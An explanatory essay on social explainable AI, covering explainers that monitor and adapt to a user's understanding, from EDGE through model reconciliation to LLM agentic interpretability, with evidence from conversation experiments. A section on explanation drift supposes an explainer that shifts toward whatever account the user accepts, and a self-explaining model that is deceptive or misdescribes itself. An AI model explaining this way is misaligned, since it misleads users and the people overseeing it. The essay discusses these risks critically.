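# Social explainable AI: should explanation systems track and adapt to a person's understanding?

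## What social explainable AI proposes and where the idea came from

Explainable AI (XAI) covers methods meant to make an AI system's outputs or workings understandable to people. Most of these methods produce a single explanation, such as a chart of the factors behind a decision. Social explainable AI (sXAI) is a proposal that the system instead adapt its explanation step by step as it interacts with the person, based on signs of what that person has and has not understood.

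Researchers at the German universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld, who developed much of the idea, illustrate it with a job seeker who consults a system that recommends further training. A deep-learning algorithm compares her with clients who have similar characteristics and returns a very unusual combination of qualifications as the best available strategy. It is hard to predict what explanation she will need next. She may want a justification so that she can challenge the recommendation, or she may accept it and only want guidance on what to do now. Her needs may also change as she learns. Once she knows more about work in the health services, for example, the suggestion may make more sense to her and raise new questions.

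The field calls the system the explainer and the job seeker the explainee. The explanandum is what is to be explained, and the explanans is the way the explainer presents it. Conventional XAI fixes the explanandum in advance as the algorithm's output. In the job seeker's case, it could be the reasons for the recommendation or the steps that follow from it, and the two parties settle which as they talk. Co-construction is the view that explainer and explainee jointly shape both the explanation and what it is about.

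This view gives the explainer two tasks, monitoring and scaffolding. Monitoring means gathering evidence during the explanation about what the explainee has understood. Scaffolding means adjusting help to what she can currently manage and withdrawing it when she no longer needs it. For both, the explainer relies on a partner model, a running estimate of the explainee's knowledge and state. Backchannels, short listener signals such as "mhm" or a nod that do not take the turn to speak, provide limited evidence for this estimate. Substantive feedback provides more, as when the explainee asks a question, restates the point in her own words or comments on it. People use both kinds of signal for grounding, the process of establishing that something has been understood well enough for the purpose at hand.

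### Four designs

The job seeker might meet any of four kinds of system. A fixed explainer gives her one prepared explanation, perhaps a ranking of the factors that weighed most, and gives every other client the same kind. Much early XAI worked this way. Schmid and Wrede recall that researchers at first concentrated on highlighting the parts of an image behind a classification, and rather naively assumed that this would make the decision transparent to end-users and inspire trust.

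A personalised explainer fits its explanation to a person's known traits before it starts. It might ask how much she knows about statistics, or look up her education in her file, and then choose between a technical version and a plain one. Personalisation in this sense ends when the explanation begins, so the explainer doesn't adjust if she stops understanding partway through.

A question-driven explainer lets the user ask questions. In a recent example, *Conversational Explanations* (2025), people without AI expertise discuss a static explanation. In *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023), Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues imagine a client using an older style of question-driven system on a bank's website. He knows nothing about lending, but he can interpret a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have to be different for the result to change. He enters his income,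 credit score and the loan he wants, and the system turns him down. He then asks how the outcome depends on his income and on the amount, term and purpose of the loan. From the answers he learns that the inputs are not independent, and that small changes to several of them may achieve more than a large change to one. In time he can predict what the system will decide. He succeeds only because he already knew how to read counterfactual explanations and question them systematically, and the responsibility for reaching an understanding rests entirely with him.

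An adaptive explainer, the design that distinguishes sXAI, takes over part of that responsibility. Without being asked, it looks for evidence of whether the person understands and changes its next step accordingly. If the job seeker says "mhm" when the system explains the first qualification but falls silent at the second, the system might ask whether she knows what the second one is for, or replace the chart with an example.

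To be worth building, an adaptive explainer needs to do better than a system that only answers questions, which is a harder test than beating a fixed explanation. Anyone can now ask a chatbot follow-up questions, and the chatbot can answer without inferring their state of mind. The case for building an adaptive explainer depends on people who do not ask, because they cannot tell what they have missed or wrongly believe they have understood.

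### What counts as having understood

Buschmeier and colleagues distinguish two types of understanding. Comprehension is knowing how or why something is so and being able to put it into words. Enabledness is being able to act on it. Each can fall anywhere on a range from shallow to deep.

The main example is a short computer program that prints the song "99 bottles" with a loop that repeats while a counter is above zero. A learner with shallow comprehension can report that the program prints the song and that certain lines repeat. With deep comprehension, she understands that each pass lowers the counter and that the loop's condition checks it. She may also notice that the program will print "1 bottles", and realise that the same construction could keep retrying a download over an unreliable connection. With shallow enabledness, she can start the song at 77 or count down in twos, while deep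 enabledness means she can also fix the faulty verse by rearranging lines and combining loops.

A person can have one type of understanding without much of the other. Native speakers of English choose correctly between "I read" and "I am reading", though many could not explain the choice. A person may know all about spinning wheels and the properties of fibres and still be unable to spin a stable thread. Buschmeier and colleagues regard extreme cases as rare because comprehension and practice tend to improve each other. They say a person with a good measure of both types has agency, meaning that she can use what she knows flexibly and for her own ends.

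The distinction matters for the job seeker because how much she needs to understand depends on her purpose. She needs fairly deep comprehension of how the algorithm compared her with other clients if she wants to contest the recommendation. If she wants to enrol on a course, she may need only to know which form to send where. An explainer that pushed everybody towards deep comprehension would then waste her time with a long account of the algorithm.

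Buschmeier and colleagues offer their scheme as a heuristic and report no experiment with it. They also concede that comprehension can be observed only through abilities, such as summarising a point or applying it to a new case, which are themselves signs of enabledness. This makes monitoring difficult, because neither a human observer nor a machine can cleanly measure comprehension separately from enabledness.

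People also misjudge their own understanding. Subjective understanding is what they say they have understood, and objective understanding is what a test shows they have understood. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) measured both. The researchers varied how correct an AI system's explanations were, asked participants to predict the system's decisions, and had them rate the explanations. With fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With explanations that were only 55% correct, 37% still agreed, although accuracy in predicting the decisions had fallen much more steeply. The five self-ratings correlated with one another at .65 to .83 (1 is a perfect match), but with prediction accuracy at .24 at most.

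This is a reason to be cautious about any system that relies on nods. Buschmeier and colleagues distinguish claims of understanding, such as an acknowledgement or a satisfied answer in a survey, from demonstrations of it, such as carrying out an action or asking a follow-up question that only makes sense if the person has understood. They want systems to tell the two apart and weigh them accordingly. A nod is a claim, so a system that counts nods may be collecting something close to the self-ratings in the 2026 experiment. That experiment covered only questionnaires, however, so it supports this concern but doesn't confirm it.

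Tests of understanding also have faults. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) divides the usual questions into those that require facts, predictions of what the system will do, or free-text explanations. Multiple-choice answers can overstate understanding, because people may guess or recognise an answer they could not have produced. In the *Conversational Explanations* test, participants choose the most accurate of three image classifiers. All three make the same decisions on the five images shown and differ only in their explanations, so participants can't choose by comparing decisions, but a blind guess still has a one-in-three chance of being right. Researchers have no shared guidelines for building such questionnaires, which makes measured "understanding" hard to compare across trials.

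### From expert systems to social XAI

The idea of an explainer that checks its listener's understanding is older than the term XAI. In the 1970s and 1980s researchers built expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules supplied by human specialists, and the first ones explained themselves by restating their rules. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for the US defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues describe how later builders added user models, an earlier name for what sXAI calls partner models. Some only personalised explanations. For example, Wallis and Shortliffe's 1984 system took account of users' self-rated expertise and preferred level of detail. Others inferred and tracked what each user knew, so that the system could leave out what it had already explained.

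Mueller and colleagues cite SHERLOCK, a tutoring program for finding faults in electronic circuits, as evidence for user models. About 25 hours with it were equivalent to four years of on-the-job training. But this result is weak evidence for user models in particular. Gott, who ran the test, attributed the effect to realistic scenarios and learning by doing.

The closest ancestor of sXAI is EDGE, a system that Alison Cawsey developed at the University of Edinburgh to explain simple electronic circuits. Her doctoral thesis, *Generating Explanatory Discourse* (Cawsey, 1989), already included checking the novice's understanding among the things an explainer may have to do. *Generating Interactive Explanations* (Cawsey, 1991) split planning into two levels, one for content and one for dialogue, so that the system could deal with an interruption and then resume.

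Her book *Explanation and Interaction* followed in 1992, and Carberry's 1994 review of it describes how EDGE worked. EDGE began with a stereotype, the knowledge typical of people at the user's stated level of expertise. It planned the explanation in pieces and delivered each piece before planning the rest. It used the user's responses to update its record of which concepts the user knew. The responses could also change the user's presumed level of expertise, which changed many other assumptions. When an explanation failed, EDGE withdrew an assumption about the user's knowledge or tried a different strategy.

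*Repair Work in Human-Computer Dialogue* (Cawsey and Raudaskoski, 1990) gives examples of this. In one exchange, the user types "Huh?" without saying what is wrong. EDGE looks for an assumption that might have been mistaken and asks whether the user knows what sort of circuit a light detector circuit is. The user doesn't know, so EDGE explains that it is a kind of potential-divider circuit, then picks up where it left off. In another exchange, EDGE asks about the circuit's output voltage, gets a wrong answer, and corrects it by comparing the circuit with a heat detector. These exchanges show monitoring and scaffolding some thirty years before the term sXAI existed.

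EDGE was still limited. Users chose from menus or typed one or two words, the system composed its replies from templates, and users had little control over the direction of the explanation. In the evaluation, people used EDGE to get explanations of four circuits and then completed a questionnaire. Carberry notes that the main purpose was to find possible improvements rather than to test the approach. EDGE therefore shows that such a system can be built, but the evaluation does not establish whether users understood more than they would have from a printed page. Cawsey's preparatory work gives some reason to doubt that they did. She compared transcripts of human explanations with and without interaction and found that their content was very similar. The interactive explanations did include additional exchanges, such as checking whether the listener knew a concept before deciding how to explain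 it.

Work of this kind then faded along with expert systems. Mueller and colleagues call the period from the early 1990s to the early 2010s an "Explainability Winter". Deep learning revived the subject in the mid-2010s, but many of the new papers addressed researchers who wanted to understand how their own networks worked.

Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017, journal version 2019) argued that XAI should change direction and learn from the social sciences. When people explain, they select a few causes and contrast what happened with what might have happened instead. They do this in conversation, taking into account what the other person believes. Miller cites Cawsey's book.

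Researchers at Paderborn and Bielefeld took up the call. The German Research Foundation has funded their joint research centre, TRR 318 "Constructing Explainability", since 2021. Miller's account dealt largely with the reasoning that explanations support, whereas the centre's researchers study the interaction itself. TRR 318 reports that in the first funding period it studied explanations between people and between people and AI, modelled users, and built its first adaptive systems. It also reports that users' needs for explanation are diverse and change over time. The second period runs from January 2026 to June 2029 and concentrates on context. The researchers want systems that work out with the person receiving the explanation which circumstances are relevant, instead of having a designer fix them beforehand.

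The wider community dates from a four-day meeting at Shonan, Japan, in September 2023. In the meeting's report, *Social Explainable AI*, Främling, Lim and Rohlfing (2023) complain that current systems can only deliver an explanation, without tailoring it to the receiver's understanding or the context. The participants planned a handbook, which Springer published as *Social explainable AI* (Rohlfing, Främling and colleagues, 2026). It has 30 chapters by computer scientists, linguists, psychologists, philosophers and others. In TRR 318's announcement of the book, *Toward a More Social Approach to AI Research*, Rohlfing says that social aspects are often left out of XAI because technology developers find them difficult to grasp.

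Rohlfing and colleagues define sXAI as systems that interact with users in such a way that the explanation can adapt to them incrementally, as the context of the interaction unfolds, with human and AI both as active partners. They organise the field along three dimensions:

- Patterns are the recurring forms that explanations take, and the roles that come with them. One talk at the Shonan meeting used the example of a parent and child with a picture book. The parent calls for attention, asks what the picture shows, gives the word and confirms it. Because the routine is familiar, the child can concentrate on the one new element, the word.
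- Incrementality means that the explanation comes in pieces, and that each piece builds on what the other party has just contributed.
- Multimodality covers the use of voice, gesture, gaze and images alongside words, both to explain and to show that one has or has not followed.

The book covers difficulties with the approach. One chapter is about the ambiguity of nonverbal signals, and the last is about whether adaptive explanation makes manipulation easier.

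Much of the definition is uncontroversial. In Umeå University's *Umeå researchers take the lead in developing more understandable AI systems* (2026), Främling gives the example of a model that values a house at five million. He wants the explanation to start with the house's condition, size and location, instead of the list of technical parameters that current tools supply, and to let people ask about the details. That is sensible, but a well-written fixed explanation with a box for questions would achieve it without the system monitoring the user.

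The contested part of sXAI is that the system monitors the user and changes its explanations without being asked. The case for building such systems depends on three questions. The first is whether a system can tell from nods, short replies, questions and gaze whether someone has understood. If it can't, it will adapt to noise. The second is whether adapting helps, since a system might correctly detect that the job seeker is lost and still have no better explanation than its first. The third is whether monitoring and adapting to people in this way is acceptable. The job seeker may not want an employment service to study her face while she decides about her future, and a system that learns which explanations persuade her could use them to steer her towards courses the service needs to fill.

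## The theoretical case for monitoring the explainee

Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation as a Social Practice*, use the job seeker's case to criticise existing XAI. They conclude that an explainer, human or machine, has to monitor the explainee.

### Three faults in explainable AI

Rohlfing and colleagues first object that XAI treats the explainee as passive. Developers have tended to call an explanation complete when it accurately describes the system's internal workings. Rohlfing and colleagues find four assumptions behind this: that the thing to be explained exists before anyone talks about it, that making information available is enough, that the information will produce understanding, and that understanding will enable the person to act. If all four held, the same chart would work equally well for the job seeker and the engineer who built the recommender.

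XAI also reduces social interaction to personalisation based on variables such as the recipient's role, personality, expertise and available time. Other designers try to infer the recipient's intentions, but only at a single moment. Rohlfing and colleagues want systems to take account of how the person's understanding changes, which a profile drawn up beforehand cannot capture.

The remaining fault is the assumption that the gap in the job seeker's knowledge is fixed before the conversation starts. That assumption suits scientific explanation, which aims at a complete and exact account of a given phenomenon. In everyday life, people often discover what they don't know only after someone starts explaining. Once the job seeker learns what work in the health services involves, for example, she may want to know whether her old certificate counts towards it. Rohlfing and colleagues therefore call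 the explanandum (the thing to be explained) a "moving target".

The argument from these faults to monitoring runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation succeeds only if the explainee ends up with the understanding she needs for her purpose.
2. What she needs and what she has understood differ from person to person and change during the conversation, so nobody can settle them beforehand.
3. The explainer cannot observe her understanding directly, but her behaviour provides evidence of it.
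4. An explainer who acts on this evidence will choose better next steps than one who ignores it.
5. Therefore, an explainable AI system should monitor the explainee and adjust its help accordingly.

The first two premises are plausible for someone like the job seeker, though less so for an auditor who wants a full technical record. Premises 3 and 4 are empirical, and in 2021 they had little support from research on explanations. Rohlfing and colleagues cite an experiment by Clark and Krych in which pairs who could not monitor each other made eight times as many errors, but say researchers still need to verify such findings for explanatory dialogue. They also concede that nobody has yet established which kinds of scaffolding explainers use, or what prompts them to choose one over another.

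### The formal scheme

Rohlfing and colleagues express the process in a few symbols, where ER stands for the explainer, EE for the explainee and t for a point in the conversation:

- C_EE[t] is the explainee's understanding of the explanandum at that point.
- M_ER(C_EE[t]) is the explainer's estimate of that understanding, which the explainer has to infer from her signals.
- G_ER[t] is the goal, meaning what the explainer wants her to understand. It carries a time index because it can change too.
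- Δ(G_ER[t], M_ER(C_EE[t])) is the difference between the goal and the estimate.

The explainer predicts how the explainee will react if she has understood, compares this prediction with what she does, and revises the estimate of her understanding. The explainer then chooses what to explain next to bring that estimate closer to the goal, and the cycle repeats.

The paper leaves Δ undefined. It lists as open questions how the explainer should infer the estimate, calculate the difference, respond to it and revise the goal. The scheme identifies the quantities a system needs but does not specify how to compute them, so the developers of working systems such as SNAPE-PM have had to devise their own methods.

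An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on these choices. Suppose the system's goal is for the job seeker to understand three points, each to a level of at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simplest measure subtracts the estimated level from the required level and counts a negative result as zero.

| Point to understand | Needed | Estimated | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system compared her with similar clients | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
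| It rated combinations of qualifications, not single ones | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Why it paired a care course with bookkeeping | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If the system always addresses the largest shortfall, it will explain the pairing next. But the pairing may make no sense to someone who doesn't yet see that the system rates combinations. The system should then explain combinations first, even though that shortfall is only half as large. Subtraction gives only the size of each shortfall, so somebody has to tell the system which points depend on which.

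The estimates may also be wrong. Suppose the job seeker understood combinations well, at 0.85, but the system estimated 0.5 because she had gone quiet. Going back over combinations would then waste her time, and the pairing was the right next step after all. Overestimating her understanding can do more damage. If she nodded politely at the comparison with other clients and her real level is 0.3, the true shortfall is 0.5, but the system has recorded zero. It will not return to the comparison, and it will build the rest of the explanation on something she hasn't grasped.

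The goal also matters. If she decides simply to enrol, a level of 0.2 may be enough for combinations and for the pairing. Every shortfall is then zero and the system can stop. If she wants to contest the recommendation, the designer might give combinations three times the weight of the other points. Their weighted shortfall then becomes 0.9, which now exceeds the 0.6 for the pairing.

A single score also doesn't distinguish ignorance from error. With a score of 0.2, the job seeker may have no idea why the system paired the two courses, in which case she needs new information. Or she may be convinced that it mixed up her file with someone else's, in which case she needs a correction.

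### The five jobs and the setting

The scheme covers only the moment-to-moment exchange. Rohlfing and colleagues place it inside a larger structure they call a social practice, an established but flexible pattern of joint action towards a goal. They describe this structure in words and acknowledge that the formal scheme does not yet include it.

Part of it is the usual course of an explanation. Rohlfing and colleagues take from the linguist Morek a list of five "jobs" that the participants carry out together:

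1. They establish that the topic is relevant.
2. They settle what needs explaining.
3. They work through the procedures, concepts or causes involved, which is the core of the explanation.
4. They close the explanation.
5. They move on to other talk.

Most XAI methods do only the third job. An adaptive explainer would also have to take part in the second and recognise when the fourth is due.

It can be hard to recognise when an explanation should end. For *How to End an Explanation*, Lohmer examined 22 conversations in which one person explained the board game Quarto to another. In one, the listener says "okay" and "let us see", apparently ready to finish, but the explainer goes back to the third job and points out that there are eight pieces with each property (eight round, eight square, eight light, eight dark). The explanation ends only when the listener proposes a game. In another, the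 listener says they can imagine the game quite well, has no questions and praises the explanation, and then restates the main rules with some help from the explainer.

A listener who restates the explanation demonstrates understanding, while one who offers praise only claims to understand. An "okay" near the end may mean only that the listener wants to start playing. Lohmer found that the person who knows less is more likely to signal that the explanation can end, so a system will often receive this signal from someone poorly placed to judge. Lohmer leaves open whether explainers systematically jump back to the third job or the laboratory setting produced the pattern.

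The explainee can help build the explanation as well as signal understanding. In an exploratory study of medical consultations, Fisher, Lohmer and colleagues found that doctors and patients both contribute to the explaining. They recommend that artificial explainers let the explainee, as well as the system, start a dialogue or ask for a stretch of uninterrupted explanation.

The setting also assigns roles, which create expectations about who asks and who answers. Tutors, for example, ask questions that they expect the learner to answer. At an employment service, the system appears as the adviser who knows more, and the job seeker may feel obliged to show that she has followed. Her "mhm" is then weaker evidence of understanding than it would be between friends. The setting also limits the time available and what she can do with the answer. In terms of the scheme, it affects both the goal and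 how the explainer should read the signals.

Later work begins to formalise what the 2021 paper left informal. Hulstijn's *Roles and Relationships* (2026) treats roles as parts of a script that designers can write down as a dialogue game. Adopting a role makes clear an agent's expertise, responsibilities, norms and powers. *Structures Underlying Explanations*, by Jimenez, Vollmer and Wachsmuth, arranges explanatory dialogue in levels, from short patterns within and between turns to whole types of dialogue such as inquiry or deliberation. Both chapters appear in Rohlfing and colleagues' 2026 handbook, where the five jobs belong to the level between those patterns and dialogue types. The two chapters give designers a more precise vocabulary, but only experiments can show whether a system that follows the jobs explains better.

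### Other theories that call for a model of the listener

Researchers outside the Paderborn and Bielefeld group have reached similar conclusions from different starting points. Some also specify more exactly what the explainer should compute.

Luo, Studer and Dastani (2023), in *Providing personalized Explanations*, use formal logic. Despite the title, their explainer adapts during the conversation. They represent an explanation as a tree that runs from starting assumptions through inference steps to a claim. A person understands the explanation if and only if she can justify every assumption and every step in it. After hearing it, she marks each part 1 or 0, and the explainer draws conclusions from the pattern:

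- If she marks a conclusion 1, she can justify everything that leads to it.
- If she marks a conclusion 0 but all its premises 1, the step between them is what she cannot follow.
- If she marks both a conclusion and one of its premises 0, the explainer can't tell whether she would have followed the step, and so learns nothing about it.

The explainer then discards every explanation containing a part that it knows she cannot justify. From the rest, it picks the one with the fewest doubtful parts, breaking ties by the fewest steps. It can repair the part that failed or explain the original claim in some other way, whichever ranks higher. Unlike the 2021 scheme, this one has a measure of difference (the number of doubtful parts) and a record of which points depend on which (the tree). Such an explainer would not continue with the pairing while the job seeker was rejecting the premise about combinations.

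Luo and colleagues also prove that if the explainer knows at least one explanation that the explainee can understand, the conversation will end with her able to justify the claim. The proof assumes a finite number of explanations and truthful feedback, which ensures that the explainer never discards the explanation that would have worked. People do not always give truthful feedback. A job seeker who marks a step 1 out of politeness may end the conversation too early, and one who marks a step 0 by mistake may cause the explainer to discard the explanation she needed. The feedback is also much more detailed than a nod, since the explainee reports on every step.

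Research on automated planning provides another argument. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) object that planning systems had explained their plans only in terms of their own model of the task, a practice they call "soliloquy". A user finds a plan strange when her model of the task differs from the system's. On their account, explaining means telling her about the differences that make the plan look wrong, which they call model reconciliation.

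One example is a robot called Fetch, which has to carry a block from one place to another. Fetch must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so the robot plans to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down. The user doesn't know about either requirement and expects the robot to pick up the block, move and put it down. The robot's plan has four actions and hers has three, so the robot appears to be wasting effort. She needs only one correction, which is that moving requires a tucked arm. Once she adds this to her model, the shortest plan she can find is the robot's.

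In the general case, the plan π* is optimal in the robot's model M^R but not in the human's model M^H. An explanation is a set of changes to M^H, and it is complete if π* is optimal in the changed model. Chakraborti and colleagues search for the smallest complete set, because a longer explanation is harder to take in. A list of every difference between the two models would also be complete but could be very long.

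The shortest explanation can leave the user with false beliefs. In the Fetch example, she still doesn't know that the torso has to be down. If she later learned this, but not that tucking lowers the torso, the robot's plan would look faulty again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a stricter kind of explanation, called monotonic, which no further correction can invalidate. Here, it would also tell her that tucking lowers the torso. The choice between the two explanations resembles that between shallow and deep comprehension. The short one is enough for someone who watches one delivery, but someone who will operate the robot every day needs the longer one.

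Model reconciliation identifies specific false beliefs, which a score such as 0.2 cannot do, but it requires much more information. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot already has the human's model, in the same formal language as its own, and that the human plans as well as the robot. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) drops the first assumption and has the robot discover the human's model through rounds of dialogue. This amounts to monitoring, although the method still requires perfect communication and truthful parties. *Order Matters* (2020) adds that corrections may work better in one order than in another, whereas Chakraborti and colleagues treat them as an unordered set.

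*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites studies with map-based planning problems in which people understood explanations of this kind and considered them necessary. These studies give some support for telling people where their model differs from the system's, but they don't show that a system can find out what a person's model is.

The newest of these proposals concerns large language models, which can hold a conversation without a purpose-built dialogue system. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that such a model should teach people about itself. In agentic interpretability, the model takes the initiative in helping the user, does so over many turns, and builds a mental model of the user that helps her build a better mental model of it. They contrast this with "inspective"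 interpretability, which examines the model's internal workings.

One of Kim and colleagues' hypothetical examples is a language-model version of the chess program AlphaZero, which has strategies that human experts do not know. It would find out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, and then set puzzles just beyond what she could solve alone. This is scaffolding in the sXAI sense, but whereas the job seeker wants to understand one recommendation so that she can act on it, Kim and colleagues value people's understanding of AI for its own sake, because they fear that human understanding will fall further behind as the models improve.

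They also set a lower standard for what counts as a model of the user. A chatbot that remembers a user saying she knew nothing about gravitational waves already has an implicit one. On this reading, a system does some monitoring whenever it uses what a person has told it in conversation, even without a camera or a numerical estimate.

All these theories require the explainer to know something about the listener's current state, but most don't require the thing being explained to change along the way. Luo and colleagues start from a fixed claim, and Chakraborti and colleagues from a fixed plan. Liu, Li and Briskin (2026) go further in *Contextualized Dynamic Explanations*, proposing explanations that adapt to an evolving model of the audience. But the communicator still sets the purpose in advance, and the system steers people back if they stray from it. The job seeker's question about her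 old certificate might count as straying. A designer can therefore accept monitoring and reject co-construction, so the case for monitoring is easier to defend than the whole 2021 framework.

### Could the user simply ask?

A user who can ask questions may not need a system that monitors her. She knows what puzzles her, and a typed question is clearer evidence of it than a frown. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) describes how a user could follow up on an initial explanation. She could ask why the system didn't give some other answer, request more detail about one group of cases, see the most influential training examples, or change the input and run it again. In the paper's example, an image classifier correctly identifies a fish, but the user worries that it relied on the background. She looks at the influential training images, then removes the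 background from the picture and resubmits it. Because she directs the inquiry herself, the system doesn't need to estimate her understanding.

Weld and Bansal think an ideal explainer would model the user's background, but they point out that even an accurate model will not anticipate all of the user's concerns, so the system has to take questions anyway. People may also be less shy with machines. Rohlfing and colleagues mention a study by Howley and colleagues in which students asked more questions when learning with a robot than with a human teacher.

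In reply, Kim and colleagues ask us to imagine a system that readily explains things but has no information about the user. It would have to guess what she needs, and would succeed only by luck or by saying a great deal. She would have to begin each question by repeating what she doesn't know and why she is asking. This is a good argument for remembering what she has said, but it doesn't show that the system also needs to watch her.

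A better reply is that people may not think to question their false beliefs. If the job seeker is wrongly convinced that the system suggested care work because of her age, she has no reason to ask whether it did. She will base her follow-up questions on this mistake, and a system that only answers them may reinforce it. Remembering the conversation is not enough to prevent this. Liu and colleagues warn that the memory features of current language models may not distinguish what users know from what they misunderstand.

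Detecting the mistake is difficult, though. Liu and colleagues want their system to draw on the type of question people ask, how deep their follow-ups go and whether their actions are consistent, but they acknowledge that these signals may not support reliable inferences. Asking test questions instead could interrupt the explanation, so a reasonable compromise is to ask them only where a mistake would make the next part harder to understand. In the worked example, the system could ask one question about combinations before turning to the pairing.

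The theoretical case is stronger for asking people questions to check their understanding than for inferring it from cues such as nods and gaze, because Luo and colleagues' proof and the dialogue in *On Model Reconciliation* both depend on explicit, truthful answers. Constant questions would be tiresome, so these cues would be useful if the system could use them to decide when to ask, but none of the theories shows that it can.

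### Could the explanation drift from the system?

An explainer that keeps adjusting until the listener is satisfied may end up with an account of the system that is easy to accept but false. Suppose the recommender gave most weight to the job seeker's postcode. When the system gives this reason, she frowns. It then cites the growing demand for care workers, and she nods. The estimated shortfall drops to zero and the conversation ends, although demand for care workers played no part in the recommendation.

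The 2021 scheme doesn't rule this out. It compares the explainer's goal with the explainer's estimate of the listener, and it has no term for how the algorithm reached its result. The goal can also change during the conversation, so the explainer could close the gap by moving the goal towards whatever the listener finds convincing.

Weld and Bansal explain that a full trace of a neural network's prediction would be far too complex to understand, and that any simplification loses some accuracy. They propose letting users ask for more detail until they are satisfied with their understanding. But they also report that people prefer simple explanations even when a more complex one is more probable, and that merely hearing an explanation for a claim makes people think the claim is more likely to be true. They ask whether an explanation system should exploit such weaknesses or protect people from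 them. A system that learned only from users' nods could come to exploit these weaknesses even if its designers didn't intend it to.

Model reconciliation contains a safeguard, because Chakraborti and colleagues allow the explainer to change the human's model only in ways that agree with the planner's own. The robot can choose which facts to mention, but it cannot invent a requirement that the user would find plausible. Monitoring therefore helps the explainer select among truths, without letting the listener's approval determine what counts as true. The robot's model may still be wrong about the world, and *Order Matters* notes that giving an explanation can reveal such an error.

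Luo and colleagues impose a similar condition by allowing their explainer to offer only explanations that it can itself justify. This protects the explainee less than it seems to. A sound argument based on vacancies and wages may support the job seeker training as a carer, yet have nothing to do with how the algorithm chose the course. She would then have a good reason to follow the recommendation but a false idea of where it came from, so if she wanted to contest it, she would challenge the wrong reasoning.

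Both safeguards assume that the explainer has an explicit model or a set of justified beliefs to check against. A deep-learning recommender has neither, because any readable account of it is already an approximation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that language models, too, have little understanding of why they perform well on some occasions and badly on others. A language model that explains itself could therefore track its user's understanding expertly while giving her a mistaken account of itself. Kim and colleagues accept that conversation may miss important behaviour, particularly if a model is deceptive, and consider inspective methods a better fit where safety is at stake. They also suggest combining the two approaches by having researchers question a model while altering its internal components, then compare its account with the effects they observe.

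Kim and colleagues propose a test for ordinary users that does not depend on satisfaction. After the conversation, the user predicts how the system will treat new cases, and the evaluator compares her predictions with what the system does. The employment service could show the job seeker two other clients, ask which would get the same recommendation she did, and run the recommender on both. If she had accepted the story about demand for care workers, she might well choose the wrong one. The test is not conclusive, because a false account can yield correct predictions when the factor it names usually goes together with the real one. If postcode and local demand for carers are correlated, the evaluator would have to pick two clients who do not fit that pattern.

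## What studies of human explainers and tutors show

The argument for monitoring assumes that an explainee's behaviour reveals what she has understood, and that an explainer who acts on this evidence does better. Psychologists have studied both assumptions for decades in experiments on human conversation and research on tutoring. Their results strongly favour letting the explainee respond, but give much less support to the idea that good explainers succeed because they accurately track what she knows.

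### Experiments on conversation

The eightfold rise in errors that Rohlfing and colleagues cite comes from an experiment in Clark and Krych's *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding* (2004). They divided 76 Stanford students into pairs. In each pair, a director had a finished model of six to eight large Lego blocks and told a builder how to copy it. Each pair built ten models.

In 28 pairs, the director and the builder sat at opposite ends of a table and talked freely. For half of these pairs, a low barrier hid the builder's hands and blocks from the director. All 28 pairs also built five of their models with a high barrier that hid their faces from each other. In the remaining ten pairs, the director recorded instructions, and the builder later worked from the tape, pausing and rewinding at will.

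| Condition | Average building time per model | Models with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Talking, blocks visible to the director | 90 seconds | 5 of 140 |
| Talking, blocks hidden | 183 or 194 seconds, depending on the analysis | 7 of 140 |
| Recorded instructions | 245 seconds | 39 of 100 |

The eightfold rise, from 5% to 39%, is between the last two rows. The director could not see the blocks in either condition, so hiding them cannot explain the rise. Hiding the blocks doubled the building time but hardly affected the number of errors. Hiding faces had no measurable effect on anything. Pairs who could see each other's faces finished eight seconds sooner on average, but a difference that small could be chance.

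This result is not evidence for watching people, although Rohlfing and colleagues' description of it, which is correct, could easily be read that way. A builder with a tape could not ask which yellow block the director meant, and the director could not hear a hesitation or an "okay". Pairs could do both when the director could not see the builder's blocks, and they got 95% of their models right. A system that only answers questions would keep much of this benefit, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer an adaptive explainer to a question-driven one.

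The result for faces suggests that adding a camera may not help much, though in that task most of the useful information came from the blocks. Seeing the other person can matter more when speech is impaired. *The Role of Audible and Visible Back-Channel Responses in Interpersonal Communication* (Krauss, Garlock and colleagues, 1977) studied pairs of speakers with a one-second delay in the sound between them. The delay made speakers use more words to describe a picture, but not when they could see each other. With normal sound, seeing each other did not help.

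The taped instructions also don't prove that fixed explanations must fail. The worst director's builder got all ten models wrong, while the best pair made only two errors. Clark and Krych gave the worst recording to a second builder, who got nine wrong, so the instructions were largely at fault. They point out that reporters and novelists also get no immediate feedback, but have learned to write and revise in ways that prevent misunderstanding. The directors had to produce their instructions in one go, whereas a designer can test a fixed explanation on users and rewrite it.

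Video of eight pairs shows why seeing the blocks saved so much time. Builders used the blocks to show what they had understood, most often by holding one just above where they thought it belonged and waiting for the director to confirm or reject the position. In one exchange lasting about four seconds, a builder tried four positions. The director rejected the first three, each within about half a second, and confirmed the fourth. Directors broke off mid-sentence at least 44 times to respond to the builder's actions, and finished the original sentence in only 36% of those cases. When builders held a block back, apparently because they did not know enough to continue, the directors always supplied more information.

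An sXAI system is meant to do what the director does in this last case, which is to notice that something is missing and help without waiting for a question. But the director can see a block held over the wrong spot, which shows exactly what the builder has misunderstood, whereas a person who nods is only claiming to understand. For the job seeker, the nearest equivalent would be an action she takes on the recommendation, such as starting to fill in the enrolment form for the wrong course.

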